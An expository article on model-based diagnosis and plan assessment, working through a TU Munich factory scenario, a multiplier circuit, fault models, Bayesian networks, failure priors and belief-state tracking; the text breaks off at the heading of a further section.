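# Model-based diagnosis and the probability that a plan succeeds when components may be faulty

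## Background on plans carried out by parts that may have failed

Model-based diagnosis, a branch of artificial intelligence, identifies the failed parts of a system by comparing what the system does with a description of what it should do. Plan assessment uses the same reasoning to calculate how likely a plan already under way is to reach its goal, given the faults that may be present. Researchers at the Technische Universität München (TU Munich) developed plan assessment using a small automated factory, and one scenario from that work illustrates most of the basic ideas.

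### A vibration in a small factory

The factory was a laboratory test-bed, a modified production line from the company Festo with conveyor belts, a store, a machining station for milling and turning metal, and an assembly station. *Automated Plan Assessment in Cognitive Manufacturing* (Maier, Sachenbacher and colleagues, 2010) describes a scenario in which the factory makes two toys at once, a maze and a robot arm. The maze has an alloy base plate with a groove cut into it, an acrylic cover, and metal pins to hold the cover down. Each joint of the robot arm needs two metal brackets and a servo motor. A vibration sensor goes off 520 seconds into the schedule, while the machining station is cutting a bracket for the arm and the assembly station is putting the maze together.

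The cutter in the machining station becomes blunt with use. A blunt cutter vibrates and is quite likely to break, which ruins the part being cut. The assembly station nearby also shakes now and then for harmless reasons, and its vibrations can set off the machining station's sensor. The alarm therefore has two possible explanations, which could both be true at once. *Integrated Diagnosis and Plan Assessment for Autonomous Production Processes* (Maier, Sachenbacher and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier version of the case with a drill instead of a cutter. In that version, the harmless explanation was slightly more probable, but the other could still lead to a ruined part.

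The alarm puts only the toy arm at risk, because the arm still has cuts to come. The toy maze has already left the machining station, so a blunt cutter can no longer affect it. Maier and Sachenbacher (2010) reached the same answer by calculation in *Receding Time Horizon Self-Tracking and Assessment for Autonomous Manufacturing*. The alarm lowers the arm's chance of success but leaves the maze's unchanged. The production line was real, but the alarm was hypothetical, and the calculations used a much simplified software model of the two stations.

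### The vocabulary

The machining station and the assembly station are *components*, the physical or software parts of a system that can work or fail. At any moment each component is in some *health mode*, such as working, worn, stuck or broken. Health modes are usually hidden. In the scenario, no one can see the cutter's edge, and the only evidence of its condition is the sensor's reading, which is an *observation*.

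The *system model* links hidden modes to visible readings by describing how the components connect and what each one does in each health mode. In the factory's model, the sensor registers a vibration exactly when the machining station, the assembly station, or both vibrate, and a blunt cutter may break at the next cut with a specified probability. The *fault model* is the part of the system model that describes how a component behaves after it has failed. Without one, a failed component may do anything. A *diagnosis* assigns a health mode to every component in a way that is consistent with the system model and the observations. One diagnosis for the alarm is "cutter blunt, assembly station fine". Another is "cutter sharp, assembly station fine", since the assembly station can shake harmlessly as part of its normal behaviour.

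In *Model-Based Diagnostics*, a tutorial from NASA's Ames Research Center, Daigle and Roychoudhury (2016) favour writing a model over training a program on past faults because examples of faulty behaviour are scarce and learned classifiers do little to explain what they detect. With a model, the same reasoning program also works for different systems, and only the description changes. However, somebody has to write that description, and the model's quality limits the quality of the diagnosis.

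A *plan* is a sequence of actions with start times, such as cutting the maze's base plate, assembling the maze, cutting the bracket, and cutting again. Its *goal* is the condition that should hold at the end, which in the factory is a flawless maze or arm. The Munich researchers assume that a product comes out right as long as no station working on it fails. This assumption is convenient but strong, because it requires the plan itself to be sound.

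A *trajectory* is one possible sequence of system states over time, past and future. In one trajectory, the cutter goes blunt while cutting the maze's groove, vibrates on the bracket, and breaks two cuts later. In another, the cutter stays sharp to the end of the day and the assembly station causes the alarm. The early part of a trajectory explains what the sensor registered and the later part predicts what will happen, so the same list of trajectories can be used for both diagnosis and prediction. The *plan success probability* is the total probability of all trajectories that end with the goal achieved, given the system model and the observations so far. *Plan assessment* is the task of calculating this probability, or at least upper and lower bounds on it.

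### Bayes' rule

To choose between a blunt cutter and a harmless shake, we use Bayes' rule to turn evidence into probabilities. The rule uses conditional probabilities. Pr(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the share of the cases with B in which A also holds.

Suppose that a library takes back 1,000 books, of which 20 have a page missing. A scanner checks every book. It flags 18 of the 20 damaged ones, and by mistake it also flags 49 of the 980 sound ones. That makes 67 flagged books, 18 of them damaged, so a flagged book has about a 27 per cent chance of lacking a page. The scanner catches 90 per cent of damaged books, and yet most of the books it flags are fine, because sound books are so much more common. Bayes' rule is this piece of counting written as a formula:

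Pr(damaged | flag) = Pr(flag | damaged) × Pr(damaged) / Pr(flag) = 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The 2 per cent is the *prior*, the probability of damage before considering the flag, and the 27 per cent is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the book, the 27 per cent becomes the new prior and the posterior rises to about 87 per cent, but only if the two scanners' errors are independent. If the same coffee stains cause false flags on both scanners every time, the second flag adds no information.

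For the factory, the prior is the probability that the cutter would be blunt by 520 seconds, without taking the alarm into account. The system model gives the probability of a vibration if the cutter is blunt and the probability if it is sharp. The alarm raises both the probability that the cutter is blunt and the probability that the assembly station is shaking. If someone at the assembly station then reported that it had just shaken, the probability of a blunt cutter would fall again, because the shaking would already explain the alarm.

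A fault may not be detected until a later step, at a different machine. Maier, Jain and colleagues (2010) give an example in *Plan Assessment for Autonomous Manufacturing as Bayesian Inference*. The machining station drills holes, and the assembly station later pushes the maze's pins into them. A broken cutter can damage the holes, but the damage goes undetected until the assembly station tries to insert a pin and measures too much force, which sets off an alarm. A badly calibrated assembly station sets off the same alarm, so the fault may be in the assembly station or several steps earlier, in the machining station.

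### Three separate questions

An alarm in the middle of a plan raises three questions: what has failed, what will happen if the plan continues, and what should be done about it. The factory case shows that answering the first does not settle the other two.

The maze is safe whether or not the cutter is blunt, so its outcome can be predicted without diagnosing the fault. Conversely, an inspector who opens the machine and finds a blunt cutter has identified the fault but still does not know whether the cutter will last for two more cuts. The decision about what to do depends on factors outside both the diagnosis and the forecast, such as the cost of a spoiled bracket compared with the cost of a stopped line. A nine-in-ten chance of success may be enough for a toy. Maier and colleagues give the operator, or the decision program, three options: continue with the plan, stop it because it will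 probably fail, or gather more information. Gathering information may mean changing the plan by adding actions whose results help distinguish the possible faults.

Faults can matter more when time is short. Daigle and Roychoudhury give the example of a Mars rover that drives between waypoints to carry out scientific work. If a serious fault occurs, the rover has to return to its base, and the diagnosis has to happen on Mars because signals to and from Earth are delayed. In their account, diagnosis supports two further tasks. One is prognosis, which includes determining whether the mission can still be completed with the fault present, and the other is deciding on a repair or workaround.

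They also distinguish faults from failures. A fault is an unexpected change in how a system behaves, and a failure is a condition in which the system no longer meets its specification. Faults can grow into failures. For example, a cutter that has gone blunt but still cuts properly has a fault but has not yet caused a failure. An estimate of the plan's chance of success is most useful at this stage, because once the cutter has snapped in the middle of a bracket, the bracket is plainly scrap.

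### Why planners leave faults out

The planning program does not allow for blunt cutters, mainly because doing so would take too much computation. In the Munich scenario, the factory generates plans overnight for a large number of individualised products and must finish by a deadline such as eight in the morning. Planning and scheduling are computationally hard even with a sparse model. The planning model of Maier and colleagues therefore lists what each component can do and omits breakdown probabilities, gradual wear, and the passage of time.

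Planning is already hard, and accounting for faults would make the problem much larger. Maier (2008) points out in *Adaptive Abstraction of Constraint-Based Models for Self-Diagnosis and Planning* that any system with many interconnected components has a huge number of possible states. Ten components with three health modes each have 59,049 possible combinations of modes, and twenty have about 3.5 billion. A planner that allowed for faults would have to find actions that work in a great many of these combinations at every step. The factory also can't make a new plan whenever something goes wrong during the day, because planning is so difficult that only slight modifications are possible at short notice.

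The other obstacle is that some of the evidence does not exist yet when the planner runs, and more computing power would not change that. The vibration at 520 seconds happens hours after the planner has finished. A planner could in principle prepare a response to every possible alarm, but that would again multiply the number of cases. Observations are also scarce. As Maier and colleagues note in the 2009 paper, production systems typically have few sensors, so there is often no reliable sign of whether a given step went as planned. Whether an early step worked becomes clear only gradually, as later steps succeed or fail.

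The Munich approach divides the work between two programs. A planner makes the plan in advance using a simple model, and a separate program then assesses the plan against a more detailed model as observations come in. Both models come from one store of engineering knowledge about the factory, and the more detailed one covers only the components that the plan uses. Assessment is easier than planning in one respect, because the actions are already fixed and the program does not have to search through alternatives. It must still account for uncertainty about how the components will behave. The number of trajectories can grow exponentially with the number of components and time steps, so much of the research concerns approximations.

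### How the subject developed

The logical theory of diagnosis took shape in the 1980s. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) defined the general problem as using a description of a system to find the components whose abnormal functioning would explain an observation that conflicts with the system's intended behavior. In the 1990s NASA researchers applied the approach to spacecraft, where a program has to track valves and switches over time as they change mode with every command. Their program Livingstone flew on the Deep Space One probe in 1999. In 2001 Brian Williams, one of Livingstone's designers, and two colleagues introduced the probabilistic hierarchical constraint automaton (PHCA), a model of components that switch between modes with stated probabilities. The Munich group built on this model, and Maier and colleagues presented their plan-assessment method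 at a workshop in Pasadena in July 2009. Their co-author Lukas Kuhn wrote his TU Munich thesis, *Self-diagnosing Agent* (Kuhn, 2010), on combining planning with active diagnosis. One of its examiners was Johan de Kleer, a leading figure in the logical theory of the 1980s. By 2011 the group was translating its automata into other kinds of probabilistic model so that engineers could choose among many existing methods of calculation, as described in *Compiling AI Engineering Models for Probabilistic Inference* (Maier, Jain and Sachenbacher, 2011).

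### From machines to software tools

Most of this work concerned hardware. In her MIT master's thesis, *Model-based Monitoring and Diagnosis of Systems with Software-Extended Behavior* (2005), Mikaelian argued that this was too narrow, because aircraft, cars and medical devices all depend on software that affects how the whole system behaves. She used the PHCA, which can describe software as well as hardware, to monitor systems that combine the two.

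An AI agent that acts through software tools is in a similar position to the factory. Its components may be a search service, a database and a program that makes payments. It may plan on the assumption that these tools work, and it learns of a fault mainly through what they return. For example, if an agent is arranging a journey and its flight search returns nothing, there may be no flights, or the search tool may have lost its connection to the airline's data. The agent would need to try a different date in the first case and a different tool in the second, while a hotel booking later in the plan might be unaffected in either case. Software can also produce a *silent fault*, in which a component reports success or returns plausible data although it has failed, so there is no warning sign like the factory's vibration to prompt a diagnosis. The factory's engineers could list the ways in which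 a cutter wears out and attach a probability to each. Such a model is much harder to build for an agent's tools, which other companies may run and change without notice.

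## Finding the faults that fit the observations and weighing them

In the original form of model-based diagnosis, an engineer describes how each component behaves when it works and does not need to list the ways it can fail. A program then assumes that every component is working, predicts what the system should do, and compares the prediction with the observations. If the two contradict each other, at least one of the assumptions behind the prediction must be false. Reiter put this into formal logic in 1987. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program built on the idea, the General Diagnostic Engine. Earlier programs of this kind had looked for one broken component that would explain every symptom, but the General Diagnostic Engine allowed any number of components to be broken at once.

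### Conflicts in a small circuit

Both papers work through a circuit with five inputs, A to E, three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and two adders, A1 and A2. M1 multiplies A by C, M2 multiplies B by D, and M3 multiplies C by E. A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to give the output F, and A2 adds the results of M2 and M3 to give the output G. With A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, each multiplier should produce 6 and both outputs should be 12. An engineer measures F = 10 and G = 12.

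The prediction that F is 12 depends only on M1, M2 and A1 working. Since F is 10, these three cannot all be working. A set of components that cannot all be working, given the observations, is called a *conflict*, and {M1, M2, A1} is the obvious one here.

Another conflict follows from G, even though G has the right value. Suppose M1 and A1 are working. M1 then produces 6, and A1 can give 10 only if it receives 4 from M2. If M3 and A2 are working too, A2 adds that 4 to the 6 from M3, and G should be 10. But G is 12, so {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict. We don't need to assume that M2 works, because we infer its output by reasoning backwards from F.

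Adding a component to a conflict always produces another conflict, so a program only has to keep the minimal ones, those that contain no smaller conflict. The circuit has just these two minimal conflicts.

Every diagnosis has to include at least one broken component from each conflict, which makes it a *hitting set* of the conflicts. M1 and A1 belong to both conflicts, so either is enough by itself. M2 belongs only to {M1, M2, A1}, so it needs M3 or A2 as a partner. The four minimal diagnoses are therefore {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Reiter proved that the minimal diagnoses are always exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and more recent work such as *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still relies on this property.

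Reiter reserves the word "diagnosis" for these minimal sets. If the word covers every assignment of health modes that fits the readings, the circuit has 27 diagnoses, because other components may also be broken besides those that explain the readings. The observations rule out only 5 of the 32 possible combinations: everything working, M2 alone broken, M3 alone, A2 alone, and M3 together with A2. M3 and A2 have no connection to F, so they cannot explain the 10. M2 feeds A1, but if M2 alone were broken and produced 4, G would be wrong as well. The two double faults among the minimal sets therefore depend on a coincidence. If M2 and M3 are both broken, for example, M2 has to produce 4 and M3 has to produce 8 so that their errors cancel at G.

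A computer can test 32 combinations instantly, but the number doubles with every added component. Reiter's algorithm avoids testing them all by looking for conflicts only when it needs them. It first checks whether all five components can be working, and the check returns the conflict {M1, M2, A1}. Next it drops each of those three in turn from the components it assumes are working. Assuming that every component except M1 works is consistent with the readings, so {M1} is a diagnosis, and so is {A1} for the same reason. When the algorithm drops M2, the other four form the conflict {M1, M3, A1, A2}, so it extends {M2} by each member of that conflict. It skips {M2, M1} and {M2, A1} because each contains a smaller diagnosis, and finds that {M2, M3} and {M2, A2} pass the check. The search takes six consistency checks. It also finds single faults before double faults, so an engineer who considers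 triple faults too improbable to matter can stop the search at pairs.

Assuming from the start that only one component has failed shortens the search, because the broken component must then belong to every conflict. This leaves M1 and A1 as the only candidates.

### Adding probabilities

Logic gives no reason to prefer {M1} to {M2, M3}. Most engineers would, because two failures at once are rarer than one, and priors make this precise. Suppose that each component has a 0.01 prior probability of being broken and that components fail independently of each other. The prior of a diagnosis is then the product of the priors of its health modes:

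Pr(only M1 broken) = 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.0096

Pr(only M2 and M3 broken) = 0.01² × 0.99³ ≈ 0.000097

Each single fault has a prior probability 99 times that of each double fault. Turning these priors into posteriors with Bayes' rule also requires the probability of the readings under each diagnosis. Cazes and Kalech (2020), in *Model-Based Diagnosis with Uncertain Observations*, use the common simplification of treating the readings as equally likely under every diagnosis. The posteriors are then the priors rescaled to add up to one. If we count only the four minimal diagnoses, their weights are 99, 99, 1 and 1, so {M1} and {A1} each have a posterior probability of 99/200 = 0.495, and each double fault has 0.005.

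The probability that a component is broken is the sum of the probabilities of the diagnoses in which it is broken. M1 appears only in {M1}, so its probability is 0.495. M2 appears in both pairs, so its probability is 0.010.

M1 and A1 are equally probable only because their priors are equal, since the readings fit a fault in either one equally well. If the adders failed a tenth as often as the multipliers, M1 would be about ten times as probable as A1. Measuring the value that passes from M1 to A1 would break the tie, so de Kleer and Williams recommend measuring it next.

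The preference for single faults depends on how small the priors are. With priors of 0.1, as in a badly worn machine, a single fault is only 9 times as probable as a double fault, and M1's probability falls to 0.45.

The assumption that components fail independently matters more. Suppose M2 and M3 come from the same bad batch, so when one is broken the other is broken half the time. The pair {M2, M3} is then about half as probable as {M1}, rather than one ninety-ninth as probable. Any shared cause, such as a common power supply or an attacker, can have this effect, and the readings do not show that the assumption was wrong.

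Assuming equal likelihoods throws away evidence. *Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* (de Kleer and Williams, 1989) uses a finer rule. A reading has probability 1 under a diagnosis that predicts it and 0 under one that contradicts it. If a diagnosis does neither, the reading's *m* possible values are equally likely, so each has probability 1/*m*. The table below applies three versions of the calculation to the circuit, each with priors of 0.01. The last column uses the finer rule and assumes that each output could show 20 values.

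| Component | Four minimal diagnoses, equal likelihoods | All 27 diagnoses, equal likelihoods | All 27 diagnoses, finer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| A1 | 0.495 | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| M2 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| M3 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0008 |
| A2 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.0008 |

The probabilities that M1 and A1 are broken hardly change from one method to another, but the probability for M3 varies almost twentyfold. It starts at a prior of 0.01 and drops to 0.005 when only minimal diagnoses are counted, because this leaves out every case in which M3 is broken alongside M1 or A1. Including those cases raises it to 0.015, which is above the prior even though the only output connected to M3 was correct. The finer rule takes that correct output into account. G must be 12 if M1 is the only broken component, but it could be any of 20 values if M3 is broken. The reading of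 12 is therefore good evidence that M3 works, and the probability that it is broken falls below one in a thousand.

The three columns are equivalent for a program that only has to name the part to replace, but they differ for a plan that will use M3 and A2 many times and never use M1.

### From diagnoses to the health of a component

The most probable diagnosis can be a poor guide to which component is broken. Suppose that the best diagnosis is {P}, with probability 0.2, and that eight others have probability 0.1 each, every one pairing Q with a different component. An engineer who acts on the best diagnosis replaces P, although Q is broken with probability 0.8. That figure is the sum of the probabilities of all the diagnoses that contain Q, so a list that stops after the first few diagnoses can understate it.

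A plan often needs several components at once, and the totals for single components can then be misleading. In the circuit, counting minimal diagnoses only, M1 works with probability 0.505 and so does A1. But both work only if the fault is one of the two pairs, which have a combined probability of 0.01, so either M1 or A1 is almost certainly broken. Multiplying the two totals would give 0.255, which is wrong because the observation has made the components dependent, even though their failures were independent beforehand. To assess a plan that uses both, a program has to add up the probabilities of the whole diagnoses under which the plan succeeds.

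### What fault models add and what they cost

Without fault models, a program has to allow for faults that no real component would have. De Kleer and Williams give the example of a program that is given only a description of a working light bulb. It treats a burned-out bulb as no more plausible than one that stays lit after it is disconnected. *Efficient Generation of Plausible Diagnoses in a Model-Based Diagnostic Engine* also warns that a program without fault models may return physically impossible diagnoses.

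A fault model can also rule out explanations that the readings alone allow. Suppose that the parts of the circuit handle numbers in binary, and that they can fail only by having the output line for the twos digit stick at 0. The number 6 is 110 in binary, so a broken M1 produces 100, which is 4. A1 adds this to the 6 from M2, and F is 10, as measured. A broken A1 can no longer explain the reading, because its correct output of 12 is 1100 in binary, which already has a 0 in the twos digit, so F would still be 12. The two pairs are ruled out as well, because each of them would make G equal to 8. Under this fault model, M1 is certainly broken, whereas before the probability was about one half. M2, M3 and A1 are certainly working. A2 keeps its prior of 0.01, because the fault would not change its output of 12 either.

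That certainty depends on the fault model being right. If A1 had failed in a way that nobody had thought of, the program would still diagnose M1 as faulty with probability 1, and an engineer would replace a good multiplier. Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, because a nearly correct fault model can still produce a diagnosis that fits the observations. A worse fault model would be easier to detect. If every broken part were modelled as producing 0, F could only be 0, 6 or 12, and no diagnosis would fit a reading of 10. Reiter's theory implies that a diagnosis exists only if the system model and the observations are consistent with each other, so an empty list means that the model is wrong or that somebody misread the meter.

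De Kleer and Williams propose giving every component an extra health mode, "unknown", with a small prior and no description of behaviour, so no reading can contradict it. Suppose each component in the circuit has a prior of 0.009 for the stuck line and 0.001 for the unknown mode, and each output has 20 possible values. The stuck line in M1 then has a posterior of about 0.99, and an unknown fault in A1 about 0.005. The program can therefore still consider A1 if a later measurement shows that M1 is sound. De Kleer and Williams describe earlier programs that either suggested useless measurements or stopped without a diagnosis when a fault was not on their lists.

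Fault models also allow a stricter test of a diagnosis. In the consistency-based approach described so far, a diagnosis only has to avoid contradicting the observations. *Abduction* requires the diagnosis to entail them, so the readings must follow from the inputs and the health modes. "M1 is broken" is consistent with F = 10 but does not entail it, because a broken M1 could produce any output. "The twos line of M1 is stuck at 0 and everything else works" entails both F = 10 and G = 12.

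Abduction rules out more diagnoses and explains more than consistency does, but it requires every health mode to determine the component's output exactly. The unknown mode cannot do this, and software often cannot either. Cazes and Kalech treat program debugging as a consistency problem because a test can pass even when it runs buggy code, so knowing that the code has a bug does not determine whether the test will pass. Abduction is attractive when engineers know the failure modes well, as with a valve or a logic gate. Requiring a diagnosis to entail the observations when the failure modes are poorly known would reject the true explanation along with the absurd ones.

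### Diagnosis in a Bayesian network

The calculations above list the diagnoses and then weigh them. A *Bayesian network* combines the two steps. It is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *A probabilistic approach to hierarchical model-based diagnosis* (Srinivas, 2013; first presented in 1994) shows how to translate a system model into such a network mechanically.

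Each component has a node for each input, one for its health mode, and one for its output. Arrows run from the inputs and the health mode to the output. The table at the output node contains only ones and zeros, because the inputs and health mode determine the output. The health-mode node holds the component's prior. Srinivas then connects the components by drawing an arrow from each output to each input it feeds. For the circuit above, this gives a network with five health-mode nodes and links from M2 to both adders.

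To make a diagnosis, an engineer enters the measured values and runs a standard updating algorithm, which computes the posterior at every node. The posterior at a health-mode node gives the probability that the component is broken, summed over all the diagnoses, so the engineer doesn't have to decide how many diagnoses to list. The algorithm also automatically accounts for evidence such as the correct reading at G.

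The method needs a complete fault model, because the output's table must also have an entry for a broken component. Where no fault model exists, a modeller can assume that a broken component produces every output with equal probability, which amounts to the 1/*m* rule again. The method also cannot directly represent a loop, such as a heater whose thermostat responds to the heater's own heat, because a Bayesian network cannot contain a circle of arrows.

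Srinivas also uses the network to handle systems described at several levels of detail. For example, an Xor gate, whose output is 1 when its two inputs differ, may consist of four simpler gates. Each of these can be working or broken, which gives 16 combinations, and a rule such as "the gate is broken if anything inside it is" maps 15 of them to "broken". The program can calculate in advance how the gate behaves as a whole and leave out its interior. If the engineer later wants to know which part has failed, the program continues the calculation inside the gate without repeating the rest of the system's calculation.

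### Where the priors come from

An example can assume a prior of 0.01, but in practice someone has to supply the real figure, and specialists can seldom state one. Srinivas (2013), in *Modeling failure priors and persistence in model-based diagnosis*, which dates from 1995, points out one reason, which is that a probability of failure means little without a time period. A part with a 5 per cent chance of failing within a day is far worse than one with a 5 per cent chance of failing within a year.

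Manufacturers do often publish a *mean time between failures*. If a component fails at random moments, at a rate that stays constant, the probability that it has broken by time *t* is

Pr(broken by time t) = 1 − e^(−t / mean time between failures)

where *t* counts from the last moment at which the component was known to work. Srinivas applies the formula to a circuit of three gates with mean times of 100, 250 and 350 hours. After 10 hours, their priors are 0.095, 0.039 and 0.028. After 90 hours they have risen to 0.59, 0.30 and 0.23.

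Assuming a constant failure rate is reasonable for a gate that fails because of a power surge, since a surge is as likely to destroy a new gate as an old one, but not for the cutter in the Munich factory, which wears down with every cut. Srinivas allows the failure rate to change with age, so that it is high at first for parts with manufacturing defects or high later for parts that wear out. The program must then be given the time when the component first went into service as well as the time when somebody last found it working.

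Priors that grow with age can change the meaning of a reading that looks normal. In purely logical diagnosis, if nothing contradicts the assumption that every component works, the only minimal diagnosis is that nothing has failed. In the Munich factory, a search for conflicts would report no fault because a harmless shake is enough to explain the vibration alarm. Probabilities are needed to show that the cutter may be blunt.

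Srinivas's three-gate circuit is a numerical example of the same point. The 100-hour component is an And gate, the 250-hour one is an Or gate, and the 350-hour one is an Xor gate that takes its inputs from the other two. A broken And or Or gate always outputs 0, and a broken Xor gate always outputs 1. An engineer applies inputs for which the final output should be 0, and observes 0. The posterior probability that every gate works is then 0.996 after 10 hours of service, but only 0.613 after 90 hours. The remaining 0.387 at 90 hours is the probability that the And and Or gates have both failed. Both then send 0 to the Xor gate, which outputs 0 whenever its inputs agree. The correct output is still evidence that the circuit works, since it rules out every fault in a single gate, but this double fault produces the same output and is no longer rare by 90 hours.

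A program that combines readings from different times also needs an assumption about what happens to faults between them. Srinivas assumes that a broken component stays broken until someone replaces it, while a working one may fail in the meantime with the probability that the formula gives. In his example, the three gates give a wrong output after 20 hours, the engineer replaces the Xor gate, and the output is right again. Twenty hours later, the same wrong output appears with the same inputs. The Xor gate has again been in service for 20 hours, but the And gate has now run for 40 hours without replacement. Its probability of being broken, summed over the diagnoses, has risen from 0.18 to 0.33. The readings contribute nothing to this rise, because all the inputs were 0, and an And gate with inputs of 0 gives 0 whether it works or not.

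The General Diagnostic Engine could not have handled this case because de Kleer and Williams assumed that a component's behaviour does not change over time, which excludes gradual wear and intermittent faults.

### Observations that may be wrong

So far we have assumed that every sensor reading is correct, but real sensors can misread. Cazes and Kalech extend diagnosis to uncertain readings by replacing each reading with a probability for each possible true value. They assume that different sensors err independently. To find the probability of a diagnosis, they calculate it for each possible combination of true values, as if those values were certain, and weight the result by the probability of that combination.

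In the multiplier circuit, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the meter misread F and its true value was 12. The earlier analysis then holds with probability 0.95, and otherwise there is no discrepancy to explain. If we count only minimal diagnoses, the probability that M1 is broken falls from 0.495 to 0.470.

That is correct if 5 per cent is the chance, given all the evidence, that F was really 12. Cazes and Kalech suggest that the figure might come from the sensor's manufacturer, but a manufacturer's error rate is the share of all readings that are wrong. Most readings come from circuits that work, where an odd value such as 10 appears only if the meter is wrong. The calculation should then treat the meter as a sixth component with a prior of 0.05. "Only the meter is wrong" becomes a further diagnosis, about five times as probable as {M1} because meters give wrong readings more often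 than multipliers break. The posterior is 0.72 for the meter and 0.14 for M1. The gap between 0.14 and 0.47 arises because real faults are rare, which also explains the library scanner's false alarms.

Cazes and Kalech consider turning each sensor into a component, but they doubt that it would save time and leave open how it would affect the probabilities. Their experiments measure speed. One series used a standard arithmetic chip with 18 gates and 5 outputs. If all five outputs are in doubt, there are 32 possible sets of true values. Diagnosing each of the 32 separately took an average of 392 seconds. Going through the combinations of faults once, and working out which outputs each would produce, took 26 seconds. The single pass works because each diagnosis in this abductive setting predicts exactly one set of outputs. In simulated debugging problems, where one diagnosis can fit many different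 test results, diagnosing each set separately was faster.

They also tried the method on real bugs from Apache Commons-Lang, an open-source software library, where the doubtful observations were failed tests that might themselves contain a mistake. In every case they examined, the most probable diagnosis changed when they raised the assumed chance of a bad test from 10 per cent to a higher value. A guess about the reliability of the evidence can therefore determine which component is blamed, though the experiment does not show which diagnosis was right.

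### The computational cost

Diagnosis can require a lot of computation for several reasons, and in the general case it may be impossible. Reiter's theory lets an engineer describe a system in first-order logic, and no procedure can always determine whether a set of first-order statements is consistent. Such procedures do exist for circuits and many other practical systems, where the difficulty is the number of combinations.

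If each of *n* components either works or does not, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Conflicts help because a few minimal diagnoses usually represent very many others. Finding these minimal diagnoses is still hard in the worst case, because deciding whether some set of at most a given size hits every conflict is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time on some cases. Cazes and Kalech point out that there can also be exponentially many diagnoses, so even listing them takes too long. Each two-valued output whose reading is uncertain doubles the number of cases. A Bayesian network avoids listing the diagnoses, but exact updating in a large, densely connected network can also take exponential time.

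Fault models make diagnosis harder in two ways. First, with *k* health modes for each component there are *k*ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ. De Kleer and Williams tested Sherlock, their program for diagnosis with fault models, on circuits of up to 400 gates with four modes each, and the number of combinations for a 400-gate circuit has 241 digits. Second, the minimal diagnoses no longer represent all the others, because adding a broken component to a diagnosis may not give another diagnosis, as it always does without fault models. In the stuck-line example, {M1} fits the readings, but {M1, M3} does not, because a broken M3 would make G wrong. A conflict may even imply that some component is sound. Nyberg's *A Generalized Minimal Hitting-Set Algorithm to Handle Diagnosis with Behavioral Modes* extends the hitting-set method to such cases by describing all the diagnoses with a logical formula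 instead of listing the minimal ones.

Most practical programs consider only the diagnoses that matter most. *Efficient Generation of Plausible Diagnoses* ranks each component's health modes from most to least probable and starts by assuming that every component is in its most probable mode. When a conflict rules out a combination of modes, the program moves one component at a time to its next mode, making only changes that resolve the conflict, and so skips large parts of the search space.

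Sherlock similarly works outwards from the most probable combinations, and it has explicit rules for when to stop. It normally keeps no more than five diagnoses, drops any that is less than a hundredth as probable as the best one, and may stop once those it has found account for three quarters of the total probability. De Kleer and Williams chose these limits to keep the search for the fault manageable, and the limits are less suitable for forecasting whether a plan will work. In the multiplier circuit, {M1} and {A1} together account for more than 95 per cent of the probability, so the search could stop there. M2, M3 and A2 would then appear to be certainly working, although the resulting error is small in this circuit. In a system with many moderately probable diagnoses, the limit of five could leave out diagnoses that account for half of the probability or more, and all of them might include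 a fault in the one component on which the plan depends.

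## Following faults through time

The diagnoses of the multiplier circuit all use readings from a single moment. A running machine changes between readings, which makes such a snapshot unreliable. Its parts wear, so a cutter that was sharp at the start of the schedule may be blunt 520 seconds later. Some faults are intermittent, such as a loose cable that might lose one reading in five, and an engineer who checks the cable while it is working will find nothing wrong. Commands also change the machine, so a closed valve is normal before the command to open it and a symptom afterwards. A program that monitors such a machine has to carry its conclusions forward from each reading to the next.

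### The belief state

The *belief state* is the probability distribution over the system's possible states at one moment. For the factory's cutter alone, it consists of the probabilities that the cutter is working, blunt or broken, which add up to one.

A program revises the belief state in two steps each time the machine carries out a command. It first predicts where each possible state *s* may lead:

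predicted(s′) = Σₛ Pr(s′ | s, command) × belief(s)

It then updates the prediction with the new reading:

belief(s′) = Pr(reading | s′) × predicted(s′) / Pr(reading)

The update applies Bayes' rule, with the prediction as the prior. Pr(reading) is the sum of the numerator over all states, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one again.

Suppose that a sharp cutter has a 0.1 chance of going blunt during each cut, and that a blunt one has a 0.3 chance of breaking. A blunt cutter always vibrates. A broken one no longer touches the metal, so it does not. The assembly station shakes harmlessly during one cut in ten and sets off the same sensor. Starting with a new cutter, the belief state develops like this:

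| Moment | Working | Blunt | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cutter | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After cut 1, no vibration | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After cut 2, vibration | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| After cut 3, no vibration | 0.73 | 0 | 0.27 |

For the second cut, the predicted probabilities are 0.9 that the cutter is working and 0.1 that it is blunt. A working cutter vibrates with probability 0.1 and a blunt one with probability 1, so when the sensor detects a vibration, the products are 0.09 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.47 for working and 0.53 for blunt. For the third cut, the predicted probabilities are 0.426 for working, 0.416 for blunt and 0.158 for broken. The sensor then detects no vibration, which rules out a blunt cutter.

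The reading after the first cut shows that the cutter is certainly sharp. The same reading after the third cut leaves a 27 per cent chance that the cutter has snapped, because it was probably blunt one cut earlier.

This calculation requires the *Markov property*, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and the command. The belief state then contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so the program can discard old readings. The property holds only if the state description is detailed enough. For example, if a sharp cutter becomes more likely to go blunt with every cut, the modeller has to divide "working" into "new" and "used", or add a count of cuts to the state.

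Exact updating works for one cutter but not for a spacecraft. *Back to the Future for Consistency-based Trajectory Tracking* (Kurien and Nayak, 2000) describes a propulsion system with 38 components that average three states each, or about 10¹⁸ combinations of states. More complete spacecraft models have 150 or more components averaging four states, or at least 2³⁰⁰ combinations. No computer can list them all, so practical programs keep only part of the belief state.

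### The cutter as an automaton

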